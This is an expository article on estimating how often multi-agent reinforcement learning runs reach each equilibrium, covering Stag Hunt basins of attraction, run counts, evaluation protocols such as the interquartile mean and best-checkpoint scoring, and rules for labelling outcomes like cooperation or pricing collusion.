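# How many training runs are needed to tell which outcome a population of learning agents reaches

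## Why repeated training runs end differently, and what is to be estimated

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts its policy (the rule that maps states to actions) towards actions that have earned more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The standard formal model is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions. A single agent learns in an environment with fixed rules, so there is a best return it can achieve. When there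 are several agents, each is part of the others' environment and changes as it learns. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes the result as a set of interdependent optimization problems, which have equilibria rather than optima.

An *equilibrium* is a joint strategy from which no single agent gains by changing its own behaviour. In *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024) point out that games with several learning agents typically have more than one equilibrium, and that the agents can do far better collectively in some than in others. They add that most research has gone into algorithms that converge to some equilibrium. The equilibrium an algorithm reaches can change from one training run to the next when only the random numbers differ.

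A *run* is one complete training of the whole population. Its *seed* is the number that starts the random number generators, and so fixes the agents' initial weights, the actions they sample and the chance events in the environment. Runs with different seeds are independent observations of what the algorithm does. An *evaluation episode* is one play-through of the environment by trained agents, used only to measure them. A thousand evaluation episodes with one trained population measure that population very precisely, but give no information about how often another seed would produce a similar one.

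### A game with two endings

In the Stag Hunt, a standard game based on a story of Rousseau's, two hunters each choose stag or hare. In the version in Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001), a hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, while a hunter who chooses stag gets 4 if the other also chooses stag and 0 otherwise. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, because a hunter who switches alone drops from 4 to 3 in the first case and from 3 to 0 in the second. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability $x$, a hunter gets $4x$ on average from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is better only when $x$ is above 3/4.

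Now replace the two hunters with a large population and let $x$ be the share of stag players. A common model of how such a population learns is the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, explain the process underneath as imitation: an agent compares its payoff with that of another agent picked at random and, if the other earned more, copies it at a rate proportional to the difference. For the Stag Hunt the equation is

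$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(4x-3).$$

The right-hand side is negative when the share of stag players is below 3/4 and positive when it is above. So a population that starts with 70% stag players moves to all-hare, and one that starts with 80% moves to all-stag. The *basin of attraction* of an outcome is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Here the basin of all-hare is every share below 3/4, and the basin of all-stag is every share above it.

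If each run's starting share is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a quarter of the runs end at stag with a payoff of 4 and three quarters end at hare with a payoff of 3. The average final payoff is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.25. More runs would shrink the error bar around this average, but every trained population would still get either 3 or 4.

Training runs of neural networks can split in the same way. In one environment of *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for agents whose interests partly conflict, the final returns of the MATD3 algorithm appeared to form two clusters over 16 runs. A dip test, which checks whether numbers could plausibly come from a distribution with a single peak, rejected a single peak (p = 0.0036). If there are two clusters, the first seven runs came mostly from the upper one, and the lower one became clear only after the researchers added more seeds.

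### What moves the frequency

The 25% stag frequency can change even if the payoffs don't. If the starting share is drawn from the upper half of the range, between 1/2 and 1, half of the runs start above 3/4 and the stag frequency becomes 50%. For neural networks, the corresponding choice is how to set the initial weights.

Or keep the uniform draw and replace the population with two separate learners, each of which adjusts its own probability of hunting stag by following the gradient of its own expected payoff. If those probabilities are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the gradients are $4\theta_2 - 3$ and $4\theta_1 - 3$. Add them up and the sum $s = \theta_1 + \theta_2$ changes at the rate $4s - 6$, so it moves away from 1.5 in whichever direction it began. Only starting pairs with a sum above 1.5 lead to stag. They fill a corner triangle with an eighth of the area of the unit square, and the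 stag frequency is 12.5%. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved a general upper bound for this two-learner setting. With the payoffs used here it comes to 7/16, which is the chance that at least one learner starts above 3/4. (If both start below, both gradients point to hare.)

How much the learning rule matters depends heavily on the game. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, compared replicator dynamics with best-response dynamics, in which agents switch at a steady rate to whichever action currently has the highest payoff. In a single population playing a symmetric game with two actions, the basins are identical, so swapping one rule for the other would not change the 25%. With three actions, they constructed games in which the two rules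 lead to the same equilibrium from only an arbitrarily small fraction of starting points. In these games, action 3 always has a payoff of 0 and is not part of any stable equilibrium, while action 2 initially loses heavily against action 1. Under replicator dynamics, those losses nearly eliminate action 2, and action 1 takes over. Under best-response dynamics, agents first move to action 3, which reduces the share playing action 1. Action 2 then stops losing and becomes the best choice, and the population ends up playing it.

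Even a single setting inside one algorithm can change how often each outcome is reached. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents in a simplified repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with two equilibria, one in which both always defect and a cooperative one in which each cooperates after a round of mutual cooperation and defects otherwise. When the agents jump straight to a best response, they reach the cooperative equilibrium with a frequency of 1/4. When they update gradually, both equilibria remain, but the frequency can be higher or lower depending on the payoffs, within proven limits of 1/16 and 3/4.

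In the same model, runs from the same starting point can reach different outcomes. Suppose one agent always defects and the other cooperates conditionally. Each agent's best response is then the strategy the other is currently playing. At every step, each agent either switches to its best response or, with some probability, keeps its current strategy. If both switch or both stay, they remain mismatched. Once exactly one switches, they match and stay matched. By symmetry, the two equilibria are equally likely from this start.

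The measured result also depends on when the run is stopped. In the Stag Hunt with starting shares drawn uniformly, say a population has reached stag once the share playing stag passes 99%, and hare once that share falls below 1%. Solving the replicator equation gives about 20% stag, 73% hare and 7% still in between at time 5. The populations still in between all started with shares between roughly 0.73 and 0.80, where the share changes slowly. By time 10, fewer than 0.2% are in between, and the figures are 25% stag and 75% hare.

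Longer training does not always make the measured frequency more accurate, though. If agents keep occasionally switching at random, the population will eventually leave whichever state it is in, and Skyrms reports that when this variation is small the population spends almost all its time at hare. A stag frequency near 25% after moderate training would then fall towards zero after extremely long training. Game theorists call an equilibrium *stochastically stable* if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the random switches become vanishingly rare. That share describes one endless run, and it can be very different from the fraction of finite runs that end at that equilibrium.

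An outcome frequency therefore depends on the game, the algorithm, the starting distribution and the training length, and a statement like "a quarter of the runs cooperate" is incomplete unless it specifies all four. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) gives a fuller report. For each cell in a 15 × 15 grid of learning rates, it shows the fraction of seeds whose spatial pattern travels coherently after 200 training episodes, and it tracks other measures of the trained agents from 50 to 800 episodes. Most cells have ten seeds, so their fractions can only change in steps of 10 percentage points.

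### Why convergence theorems leave the frequency open

It would be convenient if theory supplied these numbers. For the most part it supplies something else. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, analysed policy-gradient learning, in which each agent moves its policy in the direction that raises its own expected return. Write $\pi$ for the joint policy, $\pi^*$ for an equilibrium and $v(\pi)$ for the agents' gradients stacked together. The equilibrium is stable if

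$$\langle v(\pi),\, \pi - \pi^* \rangle < 0$$

for every other $\pi$ close enough to $\pi^*$. Geometrically, the gradient near the equilibrium points back towards it. Giannou and colleagues proved that learning which starts close enough to a stable equilibrium converges to it with high probability.

Both endings of the Stag Hunt meet this condition. The theorem applies to each of them separately, and only to runs that are already nearby, so it cannot be used to derive the 25%/75% split between them. Golman and Page stress that stability is not even a rough guide to the size of a basin. If the payoff for hare rises from 3 to 3.96, stag becomes the better choice only when more than 99% of the population hunts stag. All-stag is still as stable as before by the definition, but only 1% of uniform starts reach it.

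High payoffs are also a poor guide to which outcome runs will reach. Russell and colleagues studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which two partners follow a sequence of moves and restart it whenever their moves disagree. Stable cooperation requires an opening stretch of mutual defection, and the best sequence keeps that stretch as short as possible. But the sequences with the largest basins had longer stretches. Russell and colleagues had no general formula for the basin sizes, so they estimated them by simulating 100,000 starting points, which amounts to making 100,000 runs that each take very little compute.

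### The quantity to estimate

Sort the possible endings into *outcome classes*, with one class for runs that have not settled. The *outcome frequency* of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \Pr(\text{a new run ends in class } k \mid G, A, D, T), \qquad \sum_k p_k = 1,$$

where $G$ is the game, $A$ the algorithm, $D$ the distribution of starting points and $T$ the *training length*, meaning the number of environment steps after which the run stops. In the worked example $p_{\text{stag}}$ is 0.25, once training is long enough for the undecided runs to be negligible. The natural estimate from $n$ runs is the fraction of them that end in class $k$.

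Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, define a close relative, the basin-entry probability:

$$p_{\text{entry}}(A, T; W) = \Pr(\phi_T \in \mathcal{B}_W).$$

Here $\phi_T$ is all the agents' parameters after $T$ steps, and $W$ is an outside criterion, such as total welfare, used to choose a target set of stable equilibria. $\mathcal{B}_W$ is a union of balls around those equilibria, each small enough that the local convergence guarantee holds inside it. With all-stag as the target, this quantity is nearly $p_{\text{stag}}$. In their own Stag Hunt, Shcherbinin and colleagues measured a cooperative basin of 27.0% for ordinary policy gradient.

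A ball usually covers only part of the basin, so a run may be heading for the target at step $T$ but not count yet. Everything outside the target goes into a single remainder, whereas the $p_k$ count rival equilibria and unfinished runs separately. The notation leaves the game and the distribution of the initial $\phi_0$ implicit, so a study has to state both. Researchers can draw the balls only in very small games. For neural networks the geometry is hidden, so they have to assign runs to classes by their behaviour.

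Martucci and colleagues take the same idea to the limit, defining a "stochastic basin of attraction" as the probability of being in a given equilibrium as time goes to infinity, for stated dynamics and a stated initial distribution. This definition assumes that learning is certain to converge. Real runs stop, so a study can observe $p_k$ only at a finite $T$.

### Four questions that need different numbers of runs

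One run that ends at stag shows that the outcome can happen. If the true frequency is 25%, the chance that $n$ runs all miss it is $0.75^n$, which falls below 5% at 11 runs. Rarer outcomes need more runs. Tang and colleagues showed that with two policy-gradient learners, the number of restarts needed to find stag with a fixed probability grows at least in proportion to $1/\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is what a hunter gains by choosing stag over hare when the other hunts stag, divided by what the same choice loses when the other hunts hare. It is 1/3 in the example and shrinks as the loss from hunting stag alone grows.

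Three stag outcomes in 11 runs prove that stag is possible, but the 95% confidence interval for its frequency runs from about 10% to 57%. Estimating a frequency of 25% to within 5 percentage points takes close to 300 runs.

Testing whether a change in conditions alters the frequency of an outcome means estimating the difference between two uncertain frequencies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 35%, a study with separate seeds for each condition needs roughly 330 runs per condition. Detecting a larger difference would take far fewer.

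Training runs alone can never show that every outcome has been seen. An outcome with a frequency of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs and a 5% chance of not appearing in 300, and still rarer outcomes may exist. Occasionally theory provides the number of possible outcomes. Russell and colleagues derived the exact number of pure equilibria in their game when agents value future rewards almost as much as present ones. For sequences of seven moves and the payoffs in most of their examples, the formula gives 17, so a researcher can check how many of the 17 were reached from the simulated starting points. Someone training neural networks in a rich environment will rarely have such a number, and can at best put an upper limit on how common an unseen outcome is.

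## What existing evaluation standards ask for and what they leave out

Published advice in reinforcement learning covers how many runs to make and how to report them, but nearly all of it is about finding which of several algorithms scores higher. It was first written for single agents and later extended to teams of agents that share one reward. Some of it also works well for finding which outcome a population reaches, but some of its most popular tools hide that outcome.

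### How the single-agent standards arose

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained one policy-gradient algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave p = 0.0016.

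That p-value shouldn't be taken literally, because ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will look more striking than others. But one such split is enough for the argument, because a researcher who makes only five runs sees only one of the two groups. Papers of the time often averaged fewer than five runs, or picked the best few from a larger number. Henderson and colleagues objected to both practices. They recommended confidence intervals and significance tests but declined to name a number of runs, and suggested using power analysis to work one out for each comparison.

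Researchers still sometimes mistake one outcome for the only possible one. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) studies how to train AI agents that work through web pages. An earlier draft reported 0 successes out of 14 for one kind of retraining and concluded that retraining could not fix the problem at all. The later version reports five runs of the same update, with scores from 0.00 to 0.86.

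The most influential tools come from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). Its case study was Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which an agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. Most papers using the benchmark had made three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues made 100 runs per game for each algorithm they studied, then repeatedly drew small sets from the 100 to see what a paper with few runs might have reported. The study took 18,200 runs and between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time.

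The usual summary on this benchmark was the median across games of each game's average score. It varied so much between small sets of runs that one published ranking of two algorithms, DER and OTR, was probably reversed. The median was also biased. For one algorithm, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 points from the expected median with 100 runs, while the algorithm's advantage over a rival was 0.08 points. Estimating the median reliably took roughly 50 to 100 runs per game, which is too expensive for most research groups.

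So they proposed three tools for studies with only a handful of runs:

- The *interquartile mean* (IQM) pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, drops the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean, and needs fewer runs than the median.
- The *stratified bootstrap* puts a confidence interval around a summary such as the IQM. It draws runs at random with replacement, separately within each task, and recalculates the summary. After many thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.
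- A *performance profile* is a curve that gives, for each score $\tau$, the fraction of runs that scored above it. With $M$ tasks, $N$ runs per task and $x_{m,n}$ for the score of run $n$ on task $m$, its height is

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau].$$

They also advised against significance tests with a fixed cut-off, which Henderson and colleagues had encouraged, and preferred intervals that show how large a difference could be.

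All of this relies on pooling scores across games, so ten runs on each of 26 games provide 260 scores. For summaries across games, the bootstrap intervals contained the true value about as often as claimed with five to ten runs per game. For the mean score on a single game, they needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and on many games they still contained the true value less than 95% of the time with 30. An outcome frequency describes a single game, so pooling across games cannot help estimate it.

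### An interval around the mean is not a range of runs

A narrow confidence interval is easy to misread as a sign that the runs were all alike. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the difference. A common 95% interval for the mean of $n$ runs is

$$\bar M \pm t_n \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar M$ is the average score, $\hat\sigma$ the standard deviation across runs and $t_n$ a multiplier that falls from 4.30 at three runs towards 1.96. More runs make the interval narrower without limit, however much the runs differ. A *tolerance interval* answers the other question. It is a range that, with stated confidence, contains a stated share of all runs, such as 90%. With more runs it settles at the true spread and stays there.

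In the Stag Hunt from the previous section, the confidence interval for the mean payoff after 10,000 runs is about 3.24 to 3.26. A 90% tolerance interval is 3 to 4, which shows the spread of payoffs across runs much better. But it would be the same if three quarters of the runs ended at stag instead of one quarter, so it can't replace a count of how many runs reached each outcome.

Single agents produce such distributions too. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm, on a task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. Most ended with a return near −450 and a smaller group near −250, for a mean of about −425. If every return were exactly −450 or −250, that mean would put one agent in eight in the better group. On another task, around 5% of runs failed badly. At that rate, ten runs will include no such failure about 60% of the time.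 In their example, ten good runs produced several standard intervals that all excluded the true mean. They found around 20 runs were enough for reliable bootstrap intervals on this task and around 30 for a good estimate of the mean.

### What cooperative multi-agent papers reported

In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) checked how far research in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) had adopted these standards. They went through 75 papers on cooperative tasks published from 2016 to 2022 and recorded by hand what each one disclosed.

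| What the paper states | Papers out of 75 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of independent runs | 53 | 70.7% |
| Any measure of spread | 49 | 65.3% |
| Number of evaluation episodes | 26 | 34.7% |
| Evaluation interval (training steps between tests) | 20 | 26.7% |
| Result of a statistical test | 1 | 1.3% |

In nearly three papers in ten, a reader can't tell how many independent observations the results are based on. The number of runs had also been falling. Papers on an earlier StarCraft benchmark typically made 10 to 20 runs, while those on its successor, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), made about five, perhaps because SMAC takes more computation to run.

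Reported scores for the same algorithm varied widely between papers. Gorsane and colleagues compared scores for QMIX, the most popular algorithm in their set, on a single SMAC map. Some of the variation came from differences in game version and training length, but scores still differed among papers that matched on both and on every other detail they disclosed. Undisclosed details of implementation or evaluation are a likely cause, though with so few runs per paper, some of the gap could be chance.

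For their best-known result, Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed existing data instead of training new agents. SMAC's creators had published raw data from five runs of each of four algorithms on 14 maps, and had concluded that QMIX was the best of the four. Gorsane and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they applied newer statistical tools to all 14 maps. They then kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a normal selection for papers in the field. QMIX's lead over an older algorithm called VDN disappeared, and VDN now appeared to learn faster. This was only one of the 3,003 possible sets of six maps, so it shows that the choice of maps can reverse a conclusion, but not how often it would. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) still cites the result as a reason why results in the field are hard to compare.

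More runs on the same six maps would not have restored the original ranking. Selection of environments is a separate problem from sample size, and it can also affect studies of outcomes. If eight environments are tested and a paper describes only the two in which runs split between cooperation and conflict, such splits will look common, however many runs were done in each.

### The protocol and its defaults

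In response, Gorsane and colleagues proposed a standard procedure:

- Make 10 independent runs of each algorithm on each task.
- Train for 2 million environment steps if the algorithm is off-policy (it reuses old experience), and for 20 million if it is on-policy (it learns only from what its current policy has just done).
- Pause every 10,000 steps and play 32 evaluation episodes.
- At the end, take the best joint policy found at any point in training and play 320 new episodes with it. The average return is the run's *absolute* score.
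- Rescale these scores to lie between 0 and 1. Then report the IQM with stratified bootstrap intervals, performance profiles, the average shortfall from a target score and the probability that one algorithm beats another.
- Publish the settings, the code and the raw data.

Most of these numbers are conventions. The 32 episodes and 10,000 steps were the most common values in the survey, but each appeared in only four of the 75 papers because so few papers disclosed any value. The factor of ten for on-policy training follows *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2021). Gorsane and colleagues acknowledge that newer work trains for much longer than 2 million steps, but they chose the lower figure partly so that groups with less computing power could follow the protocol.

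The figure of ten runs comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who found that ten runs gave good intervals for summaries that pooled 26 games. That result doesn't show that ten runs are enough for a single environment. If two out of ten runs collapse, the 95% interval for the collapse rate is about 6% to 51%.

The defaults also call for many evaluation episodes per trained population but few training runs. An off-policy run of 2 million steps has 200 evaluation points with 32 episodes each and a final evaluation of 320 episodes, for a total of 6,720. Ten runs use 67,200 evaluation episodes but provide only ten observations of where training leads. How many episodes each evaluation point needs is a separate question that depends on how noisy a single episode is.

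*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023), the survey's first follow-up, added 29 papers from April to December 2022. One measure of how fully papers report their evaluation fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022, and a fifth of the new papers did not say how they had combined their results. Papers still reported conflicting scores for QMIX on all but the easy maps. A fall of 12 percentage points is only three or four of the 29 papers, so it is weak evidence of decline, but there is no sign of improvement either. The follow-up also gives figures of 33.8% before and 31% after for papers that show a measure of spread. These are hard to reconcile with the 65.3% in the original survey, and are probably the shares of papers that show none. Most of the 29 papers must have been written before the protocol appeared, so we can't use them to judge whether it changed anything.

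A related problem appeared in offline MARL, where agents learn from recorded data instead of playing. In 2024, *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* reported that simple, carefully implemented baselines matched or beat the claimed best results on 35 of 47 datasets. It also proposed its own evaluation standard.

### How many runs are usual now

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey for 2025 or 2026, but recent papers suggest that five runs is still the most common choice. *Coordination Matters* (2026), which compares cooperative algorithms on several benchmarks, uses five throughout. So do *MAGIC* (2026), which proposes a new cooperative method, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation* (2026), a benchmark for communication between vehicles. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for running power systems, uses five runs with 10 to 50 evaluation episodes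 each.

Some studies make more runs. *GARDEN* (2026), on the automatic design of rewards for cooperative teams, uses ten per condition, in line with the protocol. Shcherbinin and colleagues, whose basin-entry probability appeared in the previous section, ran each variant of their algorithm 25 times on each of five larger benchmarks. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026) uses 30 runs. *TANDEM* (2026), by contrast, trains each method once, tests it on 100 episodes, and explicitly limits its conclusions to that single training run.

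The argument for stopping at five runs is that the interval around the mean shrinks more slowly after that. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe single-agent learning, measured this with 20 runs on each of eight environments. Averaged over tasks, the half-width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On most tasks, further runs narrowed the interval only slightly. *CRAX* still reports ten runs in its main results, with half-widths from about 5% on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest, and warns that results on a task can look stable after a few runs when they aren't.

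The case is much weaker for outcome frequencies. If a quarter of runs reach an outcome, there is a 24% chance that none of five runs will reach it, and a 6% chance that none of ten will. When none do, the results are similar and the interval around the mean is narrow, so the researcher sees no reason to do more runs.

### Two collapsed runs out of ten

Suppose researchers follow the protocol's advice and make ten runs in one environment. Eight populations learn to cooperate and score 0.9, while the other two collapse and score 0.1. The mean is 0.74. The IQM leaves out the two lowest and two highest scores (a quarter of ten, rounded down) and averages the other six. Those are all 0.9, so the IQM is 0.9, the same as if no population had collapsed.

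| Scores of the ten runs | Mean | IQM | Share of runs above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 100% |
| Eight at 0.90, two at 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 80% |
| All ten at 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 100% |

The IQM does not distinguish the first row from the second, and the mean does not distinguish the second from the third. The last column, a simple count, distinguishes the second row from both of the others.

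Confidence intervals restore some of the missing information. In the second row, the bootstrap interval for the IQM runs from 0.5 to 0.9, because some of the resampled sets contain three or more collapsed runs. A careful reader would notice that something is wrong, but could not tell from the interval that there were two separate outcomes, or that one in five runs ended in the worse one.

The IQM can also hide good outcomes. In the Stag Hunt, the runs that reached stag make up exactly the top quarter of scores. The IQM excludes that quarter, so it is 3, the payoff of a population that never hunts stag.

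Patterson and colleagues made the same objection about single agents. DQN occasionally failed catastrophically in nearly every environment they tried. In one, a few agents learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode. Trimming such runs gives a cleaner number but ignores a real weakness of the algorithm. They consider the IQM appropriate for collections of environments, where it keeps a few trivially easy or nearly impossible games from dominating the result, and they report that its inventors intended this use.

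Current papers can present the trimming as an advantage. *SACHI* (2026), which proposes a method for coordinating agents, explains that the IQM is robust to "lucky outliers and catastrophic seeds". That makes sense for comparing typical performance, but finding out how often training ends in catastrophe requires counting the catastrophic seeds.

### Scoring the best checkpoint

The protocol's absolute score is also unsuited to finding where a population ends up, because it is based on the best checkpoint from the run. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agents at some point in training. If a population cooperates at 1 million steps but has fallen into conflict by 2 million, its best checkpoint is a cooperative one, and the run counts as a success.

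When there are many checkpoints, scoring each run at its best checkpoint instead of its last can completely change the measured rate of cooperation. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a population has a 1% chance of cooperating at each checkpoint, independently of the others. About 1% of runs would cooperate at the end of training, but about 87% would cooperate at one or more of 200 checkpoints. Real checkpoints resemble their neighbours, so the gap will usually be far smaller, but the error is always to overstate cooperation.

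The 320 new episodes remove one kind of bias, where a checkpoint looked good only because its 32 episodes happened to go well. They do not fix this problem, because the checkpoint was still chosen for being good.

Agarwal and colleagues had warned against taking maximums, using the CURL algorithm as an example. The paper that introduced CURL reported the highest of ten evaluations made during training. When Agarwal and colleagues applied the same rule to DER, the older algorithm that CURL was supposed to have beaten, DER's scores were far higher than those reported for CURL.

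Milder forms of this practice are still in use. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies single agents, tests five runs every 20,000 steps and takes all scores from the step with the highest combined IQM. Every run is scored at the same step, so a run that has collapsed by then still counts as collapsed, but the chosen step is still a favourable one. Other recent papers avoid the issue by averaging over the end of training. SACHI uses the last 5%, and the study with 30 runs uses the last 200 policy updates.

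Gorsane and colleagues reasonably defend using the best checkpoint because people who train agents usually save the best version and use that one. If so, the frequency of good outcomes among best checkpoints is what the user will experience. But that frequency describes a different procedure, "train and keep the best", and a study has to say so. Agarwal and colleagues similarly treat picking the best of several runs as a new algorithm that needs repeated runs of its own.

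The defence also depends on the same checkpoint being best for every agent. This holds when the agents share one reward. When they have separate rewards, one agent's best checkpoint may be the one where it exploits the others. Choosing by total reward tends to select cooperation, so it is unsuitable for measuring how often cooperation happens.

### What the protocol is for

Gorsane and colleagues designed their protocol to rank algorithms fairly in cooperative tasks, not to tell which outcome a population reaches. They justify its statistical tools on the grounds that, with a shared reward, there is only one return to track. They call the restriction to cooperative settings a clear limitation and refer readers to other work on competitive and mixed settings. Even for ranking, a good protocol may not be enough. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, argues that it can take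 hundreds to thousands of runs to identify the best algorithm reliably.

The protocol also includes performance profiles, which do keep the collapsed runs. In the example with two collapsed runs, the profile for that one environment is flat at 80% for every score between 0.1 and 0.9, and that height is the share of runs that ended in the better outcome. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the mean of the worst 25% of runs, which would be low here.

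Both work best one environment at a time, but the standard profile pools the environments. Suppose there are five environments with ten runs in each, and the pooled profile is flat at 80%. The curve would be the same whether two of the ten runs collapsed in every environment or all ten collapsed in one environment and none in the other four. The outcome depends on the seed in the first case and on the environment in the second, where the seed makes no visible difference.

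The request for raw data may be the most useful part of the protocol for studying outcomes. If a study publishes the return of every run at every evaluation point, other researchers can use the last checkpoint instead of the best one and count how many runs reached each outcome. The reanalysis of the StarCraft maps was possible only because the original researchers had released such data.

Reporting a frequency directly takes very little extra effort. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), a single-agent study, defines success as reaching a certain phase of the task in most evaluation episodes and estimates the probability that a new run will succeed. When all 50 runs succeed, the 95% interval for that probability is 92.9% to 100%. Shcherbinin and colleagues set a threshold score for each benchmark and count the runs that pass it.

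When agents have separate rewards, a single score may not be enough even to count how many runs reach each outcome. For example, two agents might meet at a narrow passage. In some runs the first agent always goes ahead, earning 4 while the second earns 1, and in others the roles are reversed. The total is always 5, so its mean, IQM and performance profile make the algorithm look perfectly consistent, even though the runs split between two equilibria, one better for each agent.

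Benchmarks for such settings have begun to measure behaviour as well as reward. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine environments in which individual and collective interests conflict, each with its own measure of cooperation, such as the number of river tiles that agents clean for the common good. But it reports these measures as averages. In the river environment, one setting had a mean return of 1,310 with a standard deviation of 410. Those figures could come from runs spread evenly around 1,310 or from a split in which half the runs ended at 900 and the other half at 1,720.

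## Deciding which outcome each run reached

To count outcomes, researchers must first label each trained population with the outcome it reached. In the Stag Hunt this is easy, because nearly all the agents end up hunting the same animal. In more complex environments, the label depends on what the researcher measures and where they draw the boundaries between outcomes, so two sensible rules can give quite different frequencies for the same runs.

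### From behaviour to a label

The simplest behavioural measure is the share of rounds in which agents cooperate. For agents that set prices, the usual measure is the average price $\bar p$, rescaled into a collusion index:

$$CI = \frac{\bar p - p^{N}}{p^{M} - p^{N}}.$$

Here $p^N$ is the equilibrium price if the sellers met only once and $p^M$ is the price a monopolist would charge, so the index is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 at the monopoly price. Both measures describe undisturbed play. To see what else the agents have learned, a researcher can freeze their policies, force one agent to deviate for a step (for example, by cutting its price) and record how the others respond.

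*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) uses two thresholds to turn measurements into labels. If the measure is aggressiveness, policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative and those above the upper one as defecting. Policies in between get neither label, because cooperativeness is a matter of degree. Researchers can then test the labels by having cooperative and defecting policies play each other. If the payoffs don't form a social dilemma, the measure probably doesn't capture what matters in that environment.

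Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, defines outcomes as whole patterns of behaviour. Two sellers use Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-term value of each price in each situation. Demand is randomly high or low in every period. Ye runs each setting 1,000 times. After training, Ye fixes the sellers' pricing rules and follows them until play enters a set of prices that it never leaves. Pricing is "rigid" if both sellers always charge the same single price, "procyclical" if both charge more on average when demand is high, and "countercyclical" if both charge less. With very patient sellers (a discount factor of 0.96), 49% of runs were rigid and 28% were procyclical. The remaining 23% were countercyclical or fitted none of the definitions.

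A study of collusion needs both the pricing pattern and the average price. The average price alone would not have separated the two main patterns, since it was 2.66 in the rigid runs and about 2.54 in the procyclical ones. Rigid pricing was also the most common pattern among the least patient sellers, whose prices were close to 0.5, near the competitive level, so the pattern alone isn't enough to identify collusion.

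Researchers should set the rule for classifying runs before they see the results, since it is easy to move a threshold slightly after seeing 30 scores. The rule should also cover runs that yield no usable result. *Coopetition-Gym v1* chose in advance one symbol for training that broke down numerically and another for runs that the computing budget cut off, and it includes neither kind in an average without disclosing it.

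For outcome frequencies, such runs belong in a class called "not settled or unclassified", along with runs that fall between thresholds and runs whose behaviour is still changing. Suppose 60 out of 100 runs end in cooperation, 20 end in defection and 20 are unclear. The cooperation frequency is 60%, but dropping the unclear runs raises it to 75%. Ye dropped runs in which the long-run prices depended on where play started. These were only 0.06% of runs in the main experiment, so dropping them hardly mattered, but they were about 7% of the comparison runs with constant demand, which is enough to shift a frequency noticeably.

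Some outcomes differ only in name. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) gives an example in which two players each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A pair trained together might settle on any of the nine, and counting these as nine outcomes would split one kind of success into nine small frequencies, each hard to estimate. It makes more sense to group the nine levers into one class and put the tenth in another.

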